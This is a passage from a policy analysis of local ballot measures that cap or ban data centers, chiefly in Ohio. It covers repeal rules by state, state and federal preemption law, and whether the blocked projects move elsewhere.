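| Ohio charter amendment | Trenton | Never | Two-thirds of the council, or a petition equal to 10% of the last municipal vote |
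| Florida charter amendment | Edgewater | Never | Council ordinance, or a petition from 10% of registered voters |
| California ordinance adopted by voters (Elections Code section 9217) | Alhambra | Never, unless the ordinance itself allows it | Council referral, or a petition from 10% of registered voters |
| Kansas initiative ordinance (K.S.A. 12-3013) | El Dorado | After ten years | A new petition equal to 25% or 40% of the last city vote, depending on the class of city |
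| Wisconsin initiative ordinance (Statutes section 9.20) | Janesville | After two years | Council referral |
| Ordinary council ordinance | Lordstown, Ohio | At any time | No vote needed, though residents may be able to petition against the repeal |

Under California's rule, an ordinance approved by voters can be as well protected from repeal by a council as a charter amendment. Puresource News reported that after neighboring Monterey Park's June vote, the city's mayor, Elizabeth Yang, said a future council could reverse a council ordinance, but overturning a ban approved by voters would take another citywide election.

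Florida applies its 10% requirement to registered voters, the reading that Trenton's council wanted in Ohio. Under that rule, a repeal petition in a city of Trenton's size would need 820 signatures instead of 128. Edgewater's charter ban is therefore harder to challenge by petition than Ohio's caps. However, the vote itself may be open to challenge, because section 163.3167 of the Florida Statutes prohibits initiatives and referendums on land development regulations. Edgewater voted on a charter amendment that the city itself proposed, which is normally lawful, but a developer could argue that the amendment is effectively a land development regulation and that the vote was therefore invalid.

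The ten-year rule in Kansas probably explains why news reports call Ottawa's measure a "10-year ban". Banks (2026), in *City Response to Citizen-Led Petition*, explains that Edgerton's council could not amend or repeal such an ordinance for ten years, although voters could. If Ottawa's ordinance works the same way, city commissioners will be able to repeal it starting in 2036, but it will stay in force unless they or voters do so.

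Wisconsin protects voter-approved measures from council repeal for a much shorter time. Janesville's council can repeal the vote requirement for the former General Motors site on its own from about November 2028, and Port Washington's can repeal its tax-district rule from April 2028. Either council could ask voters to approve a repeal sooner.

### The same limit in a charter and in an ordinance

Suppose five cities adopted the same 25 MW limit in November 2026, and in early 2028 each has a new council that wants data centers. Where the limit is an ordinary ordinance, the council could repeal it within weeks. A Wisconsin council could not repeal it without a public vote until late 2028, and a Kansas council could not until 2036. In California, a majority of voters would have to approve the repeal. Ohio would also require a majority of voters, and two-thirds of the council would first have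 to agree to put the repeal on the ballot.

A developer with a 15-month option on its land, as in the earlier moratorium example, would lose the option before the two-year wait ended and a Wisconsin council could repeal the restriction. A company that already owns a site or is planning several campuses can more easily wait two years, and it may keep the land and support sympathetic candidates.

In some states, residents can challenge the repeal of an ordinary ordinance by referendum, which partly protects it. In Ohio, though, a referendum can require far more signatures than a charter amendment, as the comparison between Wilmington and Trenton showed. Residents facing the repeal of a data center ban might do better to put the ban in the charter, where the council cannot remove it.

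Because a charter outranks ordinances, putting a cap in the charter also blocks indirect repeal. A council that cannot delete the cap might try to redefine "data center" in the zoning code or approve a special district with its own rules. In an Ohio city, the charter would prevail over any such ordinance. If the cap were an ordinary ordinance, a later ordinance could change it without openly repealing it.

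The same protection makes mistakes hard to correct. Several Ohio cities may need to clarify whether a cap covers power generated on site, or when ten neighboring buildings count as one facility. Their councils can write rules for applying the charter, but they cannot add a missing test that changes its meaning. Alhambra has a similar problem because its definition might accidentally cover telephone exchanges. Its council could have fixed the original ban at an ordinary meeting, but it now needs voters' approval unless the new ordinance allows the council to amend it.

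## State and federal power to override local rules

A state legislature can overrule a city council and its voters, and Congress can overrule a state. The waiting periods that protect a voter-approved ordinance from a city council do not apply to the legislature. By early December 2026, Ohio's legislature had passed nothing that would undo the 21 results there. A 2025 Florida law may already limit Edgewater's ban, although a newer Florida law probably protects most of it.

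### How preemption works

A state can expressly preempt local rules with a statute that forbids local governments to regulate a subject. State law can also preempt a local rule that conflicts with it, even if the statute never mentions local rules. For example, if a state agency licenses a 100 MW data center in a city whose charter forbids anything above 25 MW, the developer cannot use the license without breaking the charter, so the license overrides the charter. Under field preemption, a court may find that a state regulates a subject so thoroughly that the legislature left no room for local rules, even those that contradict no particular state rule.

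A 25 MW cap in Ohio seems safe on all three grounds for now. The state regulates utility rates, power plants and pollution, but it doesn't issue siting permits for data centers, so a cap wouldn't forbid anything the state has specifically licensed.

### Ohio's general-law test

Ohio's constitution lets cities adopt police regulations, meaning rules for public health, safety and welfare, if they do not conflict with the state's "general laws". Zoning counts as a police regulation. The Supreme Court of Ohio defined a general law in *Canton v. State* (2002). Canton had long banned mobile homes, and in 1998 it extended the ban to factory-built "manufactured homes", according to LexPlug's case summary, *City of Canton v. State*. A state statute restricted such bans, but the court held that the relevant parts were not a general law and struck them down.

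*Canton* sets four requirements for a general law. The table applies them to two hypothetical statutes. One is a single sentence that forbids cities from banning data centers or capping their electric power. The other creates a state board that licenses every data center above 25 MW and sets standards for noise, water use and demand on the grid.

| Requirement | Single sentence | Licensing statute |
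|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a comprehensive statewide enactment | Probably not | Yes |
| Applies to all parts of the state alike | Yes | Yes, unless it exempts some areas |
| Sets police regulations of its own and does not merely limit city power | No | Yes |
| Prescribes a rule of conduct for citizens generally | No, it addresses only cities | Yes, for anyone who builds |

The single sentence would probably fail. In a similar case, *City of Dayton v. State* (2017), the Supreme Court of Ohio struck down the legislature's requirement that a police officer be present at every traffic camera. The court found that the requirement restricted cities without serving "an overriding state interest".

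The licensing statute would probably qualify as a general law, and a city's cap would then conflict with any license for a larger data center. In *Canton*, the Supreme Court of Ohio recalled a 1982 case in which it had accepted a hazardous-waste statute as a general law because the statute was part of a comprehensive scheme. That scheme let a facility with a state permit open without local zoning approval, roughly as a data center siting law would.

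Legislators might be able to block local bans without a licensing board. When Cleveland challenged a state law that displaced its gun ordinances, the Supreme Court of Ohio (2010) applied the *Canton* test and sided with the state, partly because many other statutes already regulated firearms. Including statewide rules on data centers' noise, water and power in a bill could similarly help its clause against local bans survive a court challenge.

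Putting a cap in a city charter does not protect it from a general law, because the constitution applies the same limit to charters. The two Adams County measures have even less protection, because Ohio's constitution grants home rule to cities and villages, while counties and townships zone land only under authority granted by statute. The legislature could exempt data centers from that zoning without meeting the *Canton* test.

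The Ohio Supreme Court may soon change the test. Ohio legislators tried in 2022 and 2023 to stop cities from banning flavored tobacco, and Governor Mike DeWine vetoed both attempts. Legislators overrode the second veto in 2024, and 21 cities sued, according to WYSU's *Home rule questions over ban on local flavored tobacco bans* (2026). Lower courts sided with the cities. In its brief, the State of Ohio (2026) asks the supreme court to overrule *Canton* and accept any law that operates uniformly across the state as a general law. The single sentence in the table would easily pass that test.

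Several justices resisted the state's argument at the hearing on 9 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Mixed on Cities’ Flavored Tobacco Regulation Power* (2026). A later article on 1808Delaware said the court had not yet ruled. The court could also take a middle course. Court News Ohio (2026) lists a separate question about whether judges applying *Canton* must consider all of Ohio's statutes on a subject or may consider only the challenged one. If judges must consider all of them, a short ban on local caps would be easier to defend once the state had passed other data center rules.

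### The drilling bans

Oil and gas disputes show that a popular vote does little to protect a local ban from state override. In November 2014, about 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which extracts oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. On 18 May 2015, the governor signed House Bill 40, which gave the state control over oil and gas operations and left cities only limited powers over surface effects such as noise and traffic. Denton repealed its ban the next month.

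In May 2016, Colorado's supreme court struck down a fracking ban that Longmont voters had put in the city charter in 2012. The ban conflicted with existing state law, so the legislature did not have to act. On the same day, the court struck down a five-year moratorium that Fort Collins voters had approved.

In the Ohio case, Beck Energy had a state permit to drill in Munroe Falls, but the city obtained a court order stopping the work until the company complied with five ordinary local ordinances. A 2004 state law had given a state agency sole authority over the permitting, location and spacing of wells. In *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy Corp*, Justice French (2015) held that this law was a general law and that the city could not enforce its ordinances against the company.

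The decision was 4–3 and narrower than it may appear. One of the five ordinances was a zoning rule, but it depended on the same local permit as the drilling rules. According to *Ohio Supreme Court*, a summary by the law firm Bricker Graydon, the court left open whether general zoning could coexist with the state's drilling law. A city that simply kept wells out of residential areas might therefore have won.

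All three states already had drilling statutes and permitting agencies, yet Texas legislators still thought they needed a new law. Ohio's courts could not apply *Morrison* to a data center cap until the state created a comparable statute and permitting agency. Taft's *Fracking Wins in a Close Decision* explains that the *Morrison* court also had support from a clause in the Ohio constitution that authorizes laws on mining and on oil and gas. The constitution has no such clause for data centers.

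Companies have to drill where the oil and gas are, so a local ban can make mineral rights worthless and leave the resource in the ground. A developer can often build a data center in another city, which makes it harder to argue that one city's ban harms the whole state. That argument would be stronger if most suitable cities adopted limits, as many Ohio communities already have.

An override can also be temporary. In 2019, Colorado's legislature gave local governments much more control over where companies drill.

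### Ohio law and proposals

Ohio can already override local rules for data centers' power plants, but not for the data centers themselves. The Ohio Power Siting Board can approve a large on-site plant without local consent. Under a 2025 law, House Bill 15, some applications are approved automatically if the board does not act within 60 days, according to Innovation Ohio (2026), an advocacy group. *The Power Plant Next Door* (Goodnight, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services used an accelerated state process to site 228 natural gas fuel cells in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus.

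A state certificate for a power plant does not authorize the data center the plant would serve. In a city that caps data centers at 25 MW, a developer could win approval for a 150 MW plant and still be unable to build a data center large enough to use it.

The other Ohio measures were still proposals in late November. The most important, H.B. 646, stalled in June. According to Route Fifty's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026), it would generally cut the state's sales tax exemption for data centers from 100% to 50%, but projects that use brownfields (previously developed, often polluted land) and supply their own power could get 75%. The bill would also create a separate electricity rate class and regulate water use.

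Those provisions would not conflict with a city's power cap, because none of them licenses a data center on a particular site. House Speaker Matt Huffman said he thought the bill "gives the protection to the local groups", according to The VW Independent's *Lame duck data center legislation?* (2026). The bill would override local governments in one respect. It would cap their property tax abatements for data centers at 50%, which would restrain only cities that want data centers.

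Legislators could still add a clause against local bans before the session ends in December. Senate President Rob McColley said that everything previously discussed was still open. H.B. 646's statewide rules would help such a clause pass the *Canton* test.

A leaked draft bill on eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use in return for payment, alarmed farmers two weeks after the election. It would expand the definition of "public utility" to cover holders of a state certificate for a transmission line or gas pipeline "and associated facilities", according to The Vindicator's *Just say no to eminent domain for data centers* (2026). Legal experts told the television station WEWS, which obtained the draft, that a transmission developer might use the broader definition to take land for a data center. Raw Story's *Farmers gear up for war over leaked bill* (2026) explains that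 companies could also use "quick take", in which they deposit money, take the property and settle the final price in court later.

Bill Reineke, the incoming Senate president, said the bill would not give eminent domain power to anyone who lacks it now. Even if the critics are right about the definition, taking land would overcome a landowner's refusal to sell, but the new owner would still have to comply with the city's charter and zoning to build a data center there.

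Other bills would strengthen local limits. Senate Democrats proposed a Local Development Protection Act, which would confirm that counties, townships and cities may make their own decisions about data centers (Ohio Senate Democrats' *Antonio, Senate Democrats Call for Bipartisan Data Center Accountability Legislation*). It would help most in places like Adams County, which have no constitutional home rule. But as an ordinary statute, it could be repealed by a later legislature. Another bill would void any data center permit issued without voter approval, according to BG Independent News' *Ohio General Assembly members propose sweeping bill to regulate data center development*. That would extend a rule much like Grove City's to the whole state, including cities whose councils want data centers.

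Ohio Governor-elect Amy Acton supports a statewide moratorium unless projects meet conditions such as paying their full utility costs and using union labor. Much of that plan needs the legislature's help, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers*. Such a moratorium would add to local limits rather than override them, as would most of the statewide bans that legislators in 16 states were considering in September.

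### Florida

SB 180, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed on 26 June 2025, restricts new local land-use rules in areas hit by hurricanes. It covers every county named in the federal disaster declarations for hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, and the cities inside them. The Invading Sea (2026) reported that this includes every county in Florida. Until October 2027, these governments may not adopt a "more restrictive or burdensome" comprehensive plan amendment, land development regulation or review procedure.

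SB 180 covers Edgewater and the date of its November vote, so the main question is whether a charter amendment is one of the types of rule the law lists. Florida's planning law generally defines land development regulations as ordinances enacted by a governing body, so the city can argue that the ban isn't one because voters, not the council, adopted it. A developer would reply that the council wrote the ban and that it has the same effect as a zoning rule. The city must win the same argument to defeat the objection that Florida law prohibits referendums on land development regulations.

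State officials have applied SB 180 strictly. They voided Brevard County's plan amendments for a protected coastal area even though the state had required the county to adopt them, according to *Local Impacts of SB 180* by the planning advocacy group 1000 Friends of Florida. Property owners can also sue to enforce the law, says the law firm Stearns Weaver Miller. In Deltona, in the same county as Edgewater, developers gave notice of a possible lawsuit after the city adopted a nine-month moratorium on residential development.

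Edgewater has a better defense in SB 484, Florida's 2026 data center law. When DeSantis signed it, he said it ensured that local governments "maintain the authority to reject data center development", according to Baxtel, a trade site. Courts often favor a later, specific law over an earlier, general one, so SB 484 probably protects local data center limits from SB 180.

That protection may not cover every data center that Edgewater banned. The law counts a data center as large-scale if its highest average load over 15 minutes at a single location reaches 50 MW (Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484 revisions to regulations of large scale data centers*). If SB 484 protects local authority only over sites that reach this threshold, SB 180 could still prevent Edgewater from banning a 5 MW data center. The ban would then work much like a 50 MW cap, which would still stop a large AI data center.

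SB 484 also supports some local bans by prohibiting state agencies from issuing a water permit to a large-scale data center if local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit the proposed use. Edgewater might want to copy its charter ban into its zoning code to make sure this permit restriction applies. But SB 180 restricts this kind of zoning change, so the city would have to rely on SB 484 to make it.

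The main restriction in SB 180 ends on 1 October 2027, but another hurricane can trigger similar limits. For a year after a hurricane makes landfall, local governments in a declared disaster area within 100 miles of its track may not adopt moratoria or stricter land-use rules, according to *SB 180 Passes Despite Opposition*, by the law firm Lowndes.

Florida's constitution lets cities exercise municipal powers "except as otherwise provided by law", so the legislature could override Edgewater's charter by passing a clearly worded law, without having to meet a test like *Canton*. The state could override Edgewater's ban more easily than an Ohio cap, though local opponents would find the ban harder to repeal by petition.

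### Federal powers

Congress could override local data center rules under its power over interstate commerce, but no federal statute does so now. The most likely model is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which leaves cell tower zoning to local governments but bars them from prohibiting wireless service. The Act also requires them to decide applications within a reasonable time and support any refusal with substantial evidence. A similar law for data centers would threaten outright bans and power caps first. It would also undermine Grove City's public vote, since voters do not give written reasons. The city's limits on water and electricity use might survive.

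President Donald Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that aims to speed up federal permits for AI data centers needing more than 100 MW and directs agencies to make federal land available. In a December 2025 order, he directed the Justice Department to sue states over AI regulations that the administration considers too burdensome, the Miami Herald reported. Neither order cancels local zoning. The December order also directs officials drafting a national AI law not to seek preemption of state laws on data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms.

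The White House has also tried political pressure. It called Florida officials to oppose DeSantis's AI bills, according to an NBC News report cited by the Miami Herald, but Florida still enacted SB 484.

Building on federal land is a more practical way for developers to avoid local rules, because a local ban generally cannot stop the federal government from choosing how to use its own land. Boulder City defeated the approval of a data center on a federal site, but it had to go through a federal appeal.

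Private companies on federal land must still follow some state and local rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to require an environmental permit for a private mine in a national forest. The Court assumed, without deciding, that federal law barred the state from controlling land use there. By that reasoning, a city might enforce a noise limit on a data center that it could not ban. A developer would also need water and power, and the city may control one or both.

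Federal land is far more useful to developers in some states than in others. The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada but only about 1% of Ohio, where voters decided more than half of the November measures.

### Which forms are most exposed

Outright bans and power caps are the easiest to override, because a state license for a large data center would conflict with them directly. Grove City's referendum would be almost as easy to override, because a state law barring extra local approvals would let a developer skip it. The city might still keep impact standards that did not block the project. Wilmington's rezoning referendum would also lose its effect if a state license replaced local zoning, because the old residential zoning could no longer stop the data center.

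States are less likely to override short moratoria. Texas took 195 days to override Denton's fracking ban, by which time a 180-day pause would have ended. A state could bar extensions or future moratoria, but it would rarely act quickly enough to help a developer waiting for the first moratorium to end.

Rules about a city's own property or money are the hardest to override. Janesville's voters control whether the city sells or leases land it owns, so a state siting license would not give a developer the site. Perry's guarantee applies only to companies that want specified incentives. A state could change either arrangement with a law on municipal property or tax breaks, but a general data center siting law would mostly not affect either one.

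### Legal power and political cost

Local majorities of 70% to 80% do not limit a legislature's legal power. Most state legislators also represent districts where few people voted on a data center measure. Ohio's tobacco dispute shows that legislators there are willing to overrule cities and even their own party's governor. State senator Bill Blessing, who wants to end Ohio's sales tax break for data centers, described the coalition of labor and business behind them as "very formidable".

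Overriding local rules is politically riskier now than it was for Texas legislators in 2015. Denton was one city with a 59% vote, in a state where many people earned money from oil and gas. In Ohio, 18 communities voted, all against data centers. In August, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee warned AI companies in a memo that the backlash threatened an Ohio seat, according to Raw Story. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expect Democratic victories in several races for governor to slow construction.

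DeWine can sign or veto a state bill overriding local rules until Acton takes office in January. Acton could then veto such a bill, and legislators would need a three-fifths vote in both chambers to pass it anyway. DeWine twice refused to preempt local tobacco bans and has frozen new state tax breaks for data centers, so supporters cannot count on a signature from either governor.

A law that cancels every local cap in Ohio looks unlikely in the next year. Narrower measures are more plausible, such as faster approval of power plants or easier land acquisition for transmission lines. These would help large projects without forcing legislators to vote directly against their constituents.

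If the legislature tried to cancel the city caps, it would probably help Conserve Ohio's campaign to put its 25 MW limit in the state constitution in 2027. The group is already collecting signatures. If the amendment passed, the legislature could not override it by statute, and only another statewide vote or a federal law could remove the limit.

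## Whether projects move elsewhere

A city's limit on data centers applies only within its boundaries, even if the courts and the state legislature leave it in place. A developer that cannot build in the city may be able to build just outside it.

### Across the city line

In Ohio, a power cap in a city's charter does not apply to unincorporated land, which lies outside cities and villages and is governed locally by townships. A township's three elected trustees may zone the land themselves or leave zoning to the county, and some land has no zoning at all, as in Adams County before the November vote. Township residents usually have no charter to amend, so they cannot copy the city campaigns, but they can petition for a referendum on a zoning change.

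Annexation moves land from a township into a neighboring city or village. Developers often want this because a city can supply water and sewers and grant tax breaks. Prologis, whose site is already inside Trenton, received a 15-year tax abatement. It also paid about $2.5 million to the city's water utility and $210,400 for sewer capacity, WYSU reported. Annexation also lets a city apply its own zoning, which helps a developer if the city is more welcoming than the township. It matters less for electricity, because most Ohio utilities have fixed service areas that do not follow city limits.

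Baxtel reports that the developer Vantage Data Centers used annexation to move its site from Walnut Township into Millersport, a village east of Columbus, and that construction began in May 2026. Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, lists the campus at 800 MW on 500 acres.

### Amazon's site outside Trenton

Amazon Web Services has proposed a data center campus on about 601 acres next to Trenton (358 in St. Clair Township and 243 in Madison Township). *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026), an article on the investor news site AIStockWire, says the campus would have 18 buildings but gives no power figure. Other planned campuses range from about 1 MW per acre near Upper Sandusky to 2.3 MW per acre in Joliet. At those densities, Amazon's site could support roughly 620 to 1,360 MW.

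Trenton petitioned to annex the land under an expedited Ohio procedure for economic development projects that bring more than $10 million in private investment and at least $1 million in annual payroll. Amazon offered each township $5 million not to object, according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station. Madison Township collects only about $3 million a year in taxes, but its trustees objected unanimously in August. St. Clair's trustees also voted against the annexation.

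Madison's trustees wanted written commitments on traffic, road maintenance, noise, wastewater and stormwater. Their president, Jeff Willoughby, also argued that state law discourages annexations that leave "islands" a township cannot easily serve, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026). Amazon could have afforded to offer more. At $10 million per megawatt, even a 620 MW campus would cost $6.2 billion, and the two payments together came to less than 0.2% of that.

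Trenton's annexation plan had already stalled before the vote. The city had withdrawn its petition by 15 September, seven weeks earlier, according to *Public hearing canceled after Trenton withdraws annexation petition* (Knobel, 2026). Nissley reported on election night that the city's new power cap blocks the plan. The cap still allows annexation, but it removes Amazon's reason to want it, because the land would come under the 25 MW limit on joining the city.

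Amazon kept pursuing the project after the city withdrew its annexation request, and held an open house on 15 October, Nissley (2026) reported in *An Amazon 'science fair' and quashed legislation*. The company might instead seek approval from the townships, according to Halloran (2026) in *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center. What's next?* The townships had prepared for possible development by taking steps to create a tax increment financing district on the 600 acres, which could let them keep receiving new property tax revenue even after an annexation, WCPO reported. This suggests that the trustees might have accepted the project on better terms.

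St. Clair Township has since moved to block data centers on its part of the site. *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers* (Shakur, 2026) reports that two zoning boards acted against the campus a week after Trenton's vote. On 7 December the trustees voted to ban data centers, which may stop Amazon's project, according to *St. Clair Township trustees vote to ban data centers* (Barrier, 2026). Township zoning amendments in Ohio normally take effect after 30 days, so Amazon might try to file a complete application before early January. That would help only if the current zoning already allows a data center on the land, which is unlikely for farmland.

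Madison Township's 243 acres could still hold about 250 to 550 MW, enough for a large AI data center. Madison does not control its own zoning, so the decision probably belongs to Butler County. On 16 June the county commissioners adopted a six-month moratorium for the six townships they zone. The moratorium will expire in mid-December unless they extend it. In WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026), commissioner Don Dixon said he was not against data centers in general, but wanted to know whether the county had enough water and sewer capacity and who would pay for the electricity. Amazon would have to answer those questions without relying on Trenton's utilities.

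The full project now looks unlikely unless St. Clair's trustees reverse their ban. They could do that more easily than Trenton could repeal its charter cap, since a zoning change needs no public vote unless residents petition for one. Before November, a developer that a township had refused could also ask Trenton to annex the land and apply more lenient rules, but the cap removes that option for large data centers.

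### The project that left Oregon

Local officials said a developer had abandoned a project after the votes in Oregon, Defiance and Upper Sandusky. That project was almost certainly Vantage's plan in Oregon, a city near Toledo. Vantage said after the vote that "this opportunity will not move forward as proposed", according to a local television report quoted by AIStockWire. The mayor had put the plan on hold in September until the vote, according to the headline of The Blade's *Oregon mayor puts data center plan on hold pending November vote* (2026). About 61% of voters approved the cap.

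Cleanview lists the site at 168 acres but gives no power figure. At the megawatts per acre used for Amazon's site, it could have supported about 170 to 380 MW.

Vantage does not appear to have announced a replacement. Construction at its Millersport campus began about six months before Oregon voted, so that campus doesn't appear to be one. The company could still expand at Millersport or return to Oregon with a data center below 25 MW, since its statement ruled out only the original proposal. Later in November, it dropped a site in Aurora, Colorado, after community pressure over energy use and transparency, according to Focal News' *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026).

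### The megawatts at stake

The table adds up the named projects that the November votes blocked or put in doubt. Where a project has no published power figure, the estimate uses its cost or acreage.

| Project | Position after the vote | MW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington | Blocked on its chosen site | 540–600 | Estimated from cost |
| Vantage, Oregon | Withdrawn | 170–380 | Estimated from acreage |
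| Meta, Piqua | In doubt; the city had already signed agreements | 1,400 | Stated maximum |
| Adams County | In doubt; needs suitably zoned land | 1,300 | Power request for 2032 |
| Amazon, near Trenton | In doubt; no useful annexation | 620–1,360 | Estimated from acreage |
| Headwaters, Grove City | In doubt; may need a public vote | 250–300 | Opponents' estimate |
| Prologis, Trenton | In doubt; in court | 250 | Stated |
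| Smartland, near Upper Sandusky | In doubt; may lie outside the city | 150 | Size of its planned gas plant |
| **Total** | | **4,680–5,740** | |

Only the first two projects, which together account for about 710 to 980 MW, had clearly lost their sites by early December. Meta's project and the one in Adams County make up about half the total, and their figures are for full build-outs that might never happen. AIStockWire says it is unclear whether Piqua's measure applies to Meta at all. It also lists Piqua and Granville among eight Ohio places with 25 MW caps, so an outright ban in either place is less likely than Trapnell's list suggests.

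The total leaves out Amazon's project in Sunbury, Thor's in Urbana, EdgeConneX's in Ashville and Aligned Data Centers' in Pataskala, Ohio. Aligned was asking a judge to review the city council's refusal before voters there approved a cap. The total also omits the project in Emporia, Kansas, where 1,000 acres could hold another 1,000 to 2,300 MW. The true figure could therefore be well above 6,000 MW. The 800 MW campus in Janesville does not belong in the total because it was no longer planned by the time of the vote, and Joliet's 1,800 MW project does not belong because the vote there was advisory.

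National totals for planned data centers are hard to compare with this figure because some count every request for power, and developers often make several for one project. A demand forecast is a more stable basis for comparison, though it is older. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, projected that the country's data centers would need 74,000 to 132,000 MW by 2028. The two projects that lost their sites equal about 0.5% to 1.3% of that, and the table's total equals about 4% to 8%.

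Federal agencies plan a 10,000 MW data center on Department of Energy land in Piketon, in southern Ohio, according to WYSU's *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (2026). They announced it in March, so it was not a response to the November votes. If developers complete it, it will have about twice the capacity of all the projects in the table combined.

### The response from industry and investors

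Developers responded in different ways. Vantage withdrew from Oregon, while Prologis sued Trenton and kept building. In *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*, Ford (2026) reports that industry representatives questioned whether Ohio would remain competitive for future projects. They may be right, but they also had a reason to sound worried while the legislature was considering statewide data center rules.

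Utilities' actions are harder to link to the votes. For example, Commonwealth Edison's court fight over the Joliet project grew out of a dispute that began before the election.

AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, just after the local votes, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and the possibility that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. This last worry overlaps with the ballot measures, but it also covers Congress and state governments, which can affect far more projects. The fall in share prices therefore doesn't show how much the local limits will cost the industry.

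### Relocation or delay

One view is that local bans only push data centers to places more willing to host them. If so, the bans protect particular towns but barely affect how much AI computing capacity the country builds. The other view is that each restriction adds delay and risk, which raises costs even for developers that eventually find a site.

The clearest attempt to relocate was Townsite Solar 2's move from city land to federal land in Boulder City. The move gained little because the city won its appeal. AI companies can still go to larger federal sites, such as Piketon, when cities refuse them.

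In Michigan, developers have waited instead. Lada (2026) reported that Prologis withdrew a rezoning application for 312 acres in Washington Township in May 2026 and said it would return after the township adopted data center rules. In Howell Township, another withdrawal was likely to postpone a proposal until a six-month moratorium ended, according to The Livingston Post's *Data center opponents say rezoning request withdrawal gives control back to township*. Neither case involved a popular vote, but both show that a developer may prefer waiting for a good site to starting again elsewhere.

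Older national data also point to delay. In 2025 the tracker Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of US projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition, of which $46 billion were delayed. The tracker belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security company that may benefit if clients see local opposition as a serious risk. Its figures also do not show how many of the projects would have gone ahead on time without the opposition.

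Restrictions can also spread to the places where a developer might move. In Butler County, Liberty Township tightened its zoning although its board president knew of no data center proposed there. WOSU (2026) reported that the trustees acted because companies were building data centers elsewhere in the county. Trenton also has a cap, St. Clair a ban and the county a moratorium, so a developer who leaves one of these places now has few easy alternatives nearby.

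The direct cost of a failed site is small for a large project. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on each site before learning whether it can build, and half of its sites fail. On average, it will pay for one failed site for each success, which adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion, 100 MW data center. If each failure also takes a year and the developer tries one site at a time, the average project opens a year late. An AI company that needs the computing power soon would probably care much more about the year's delay than the $20 million.

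A developer can reduce the delay by pursuing several sites at once. This costs more, but losing one site need not hold up the project. As a result, some "blocked" data centers were backups that the developer never expected to build, so the megawatts in the table may overstate the loss.

The November votes are therefore more likely to change where and when companies build than to reduce national AI capacity by much. The effect within Ohio could be larger, especially if more townships follow St. Clair. According to AIStockWire, Conserve Ohio says it has collected 130,000 of the more than 400,000 signatures it needs for its amendment setting a statewide 25 MW limit, though nobody has verified that count. If voters approved the amendment, moving from a city to a township would no longer help, and most developers of large AI data centers would have to look outside the state.
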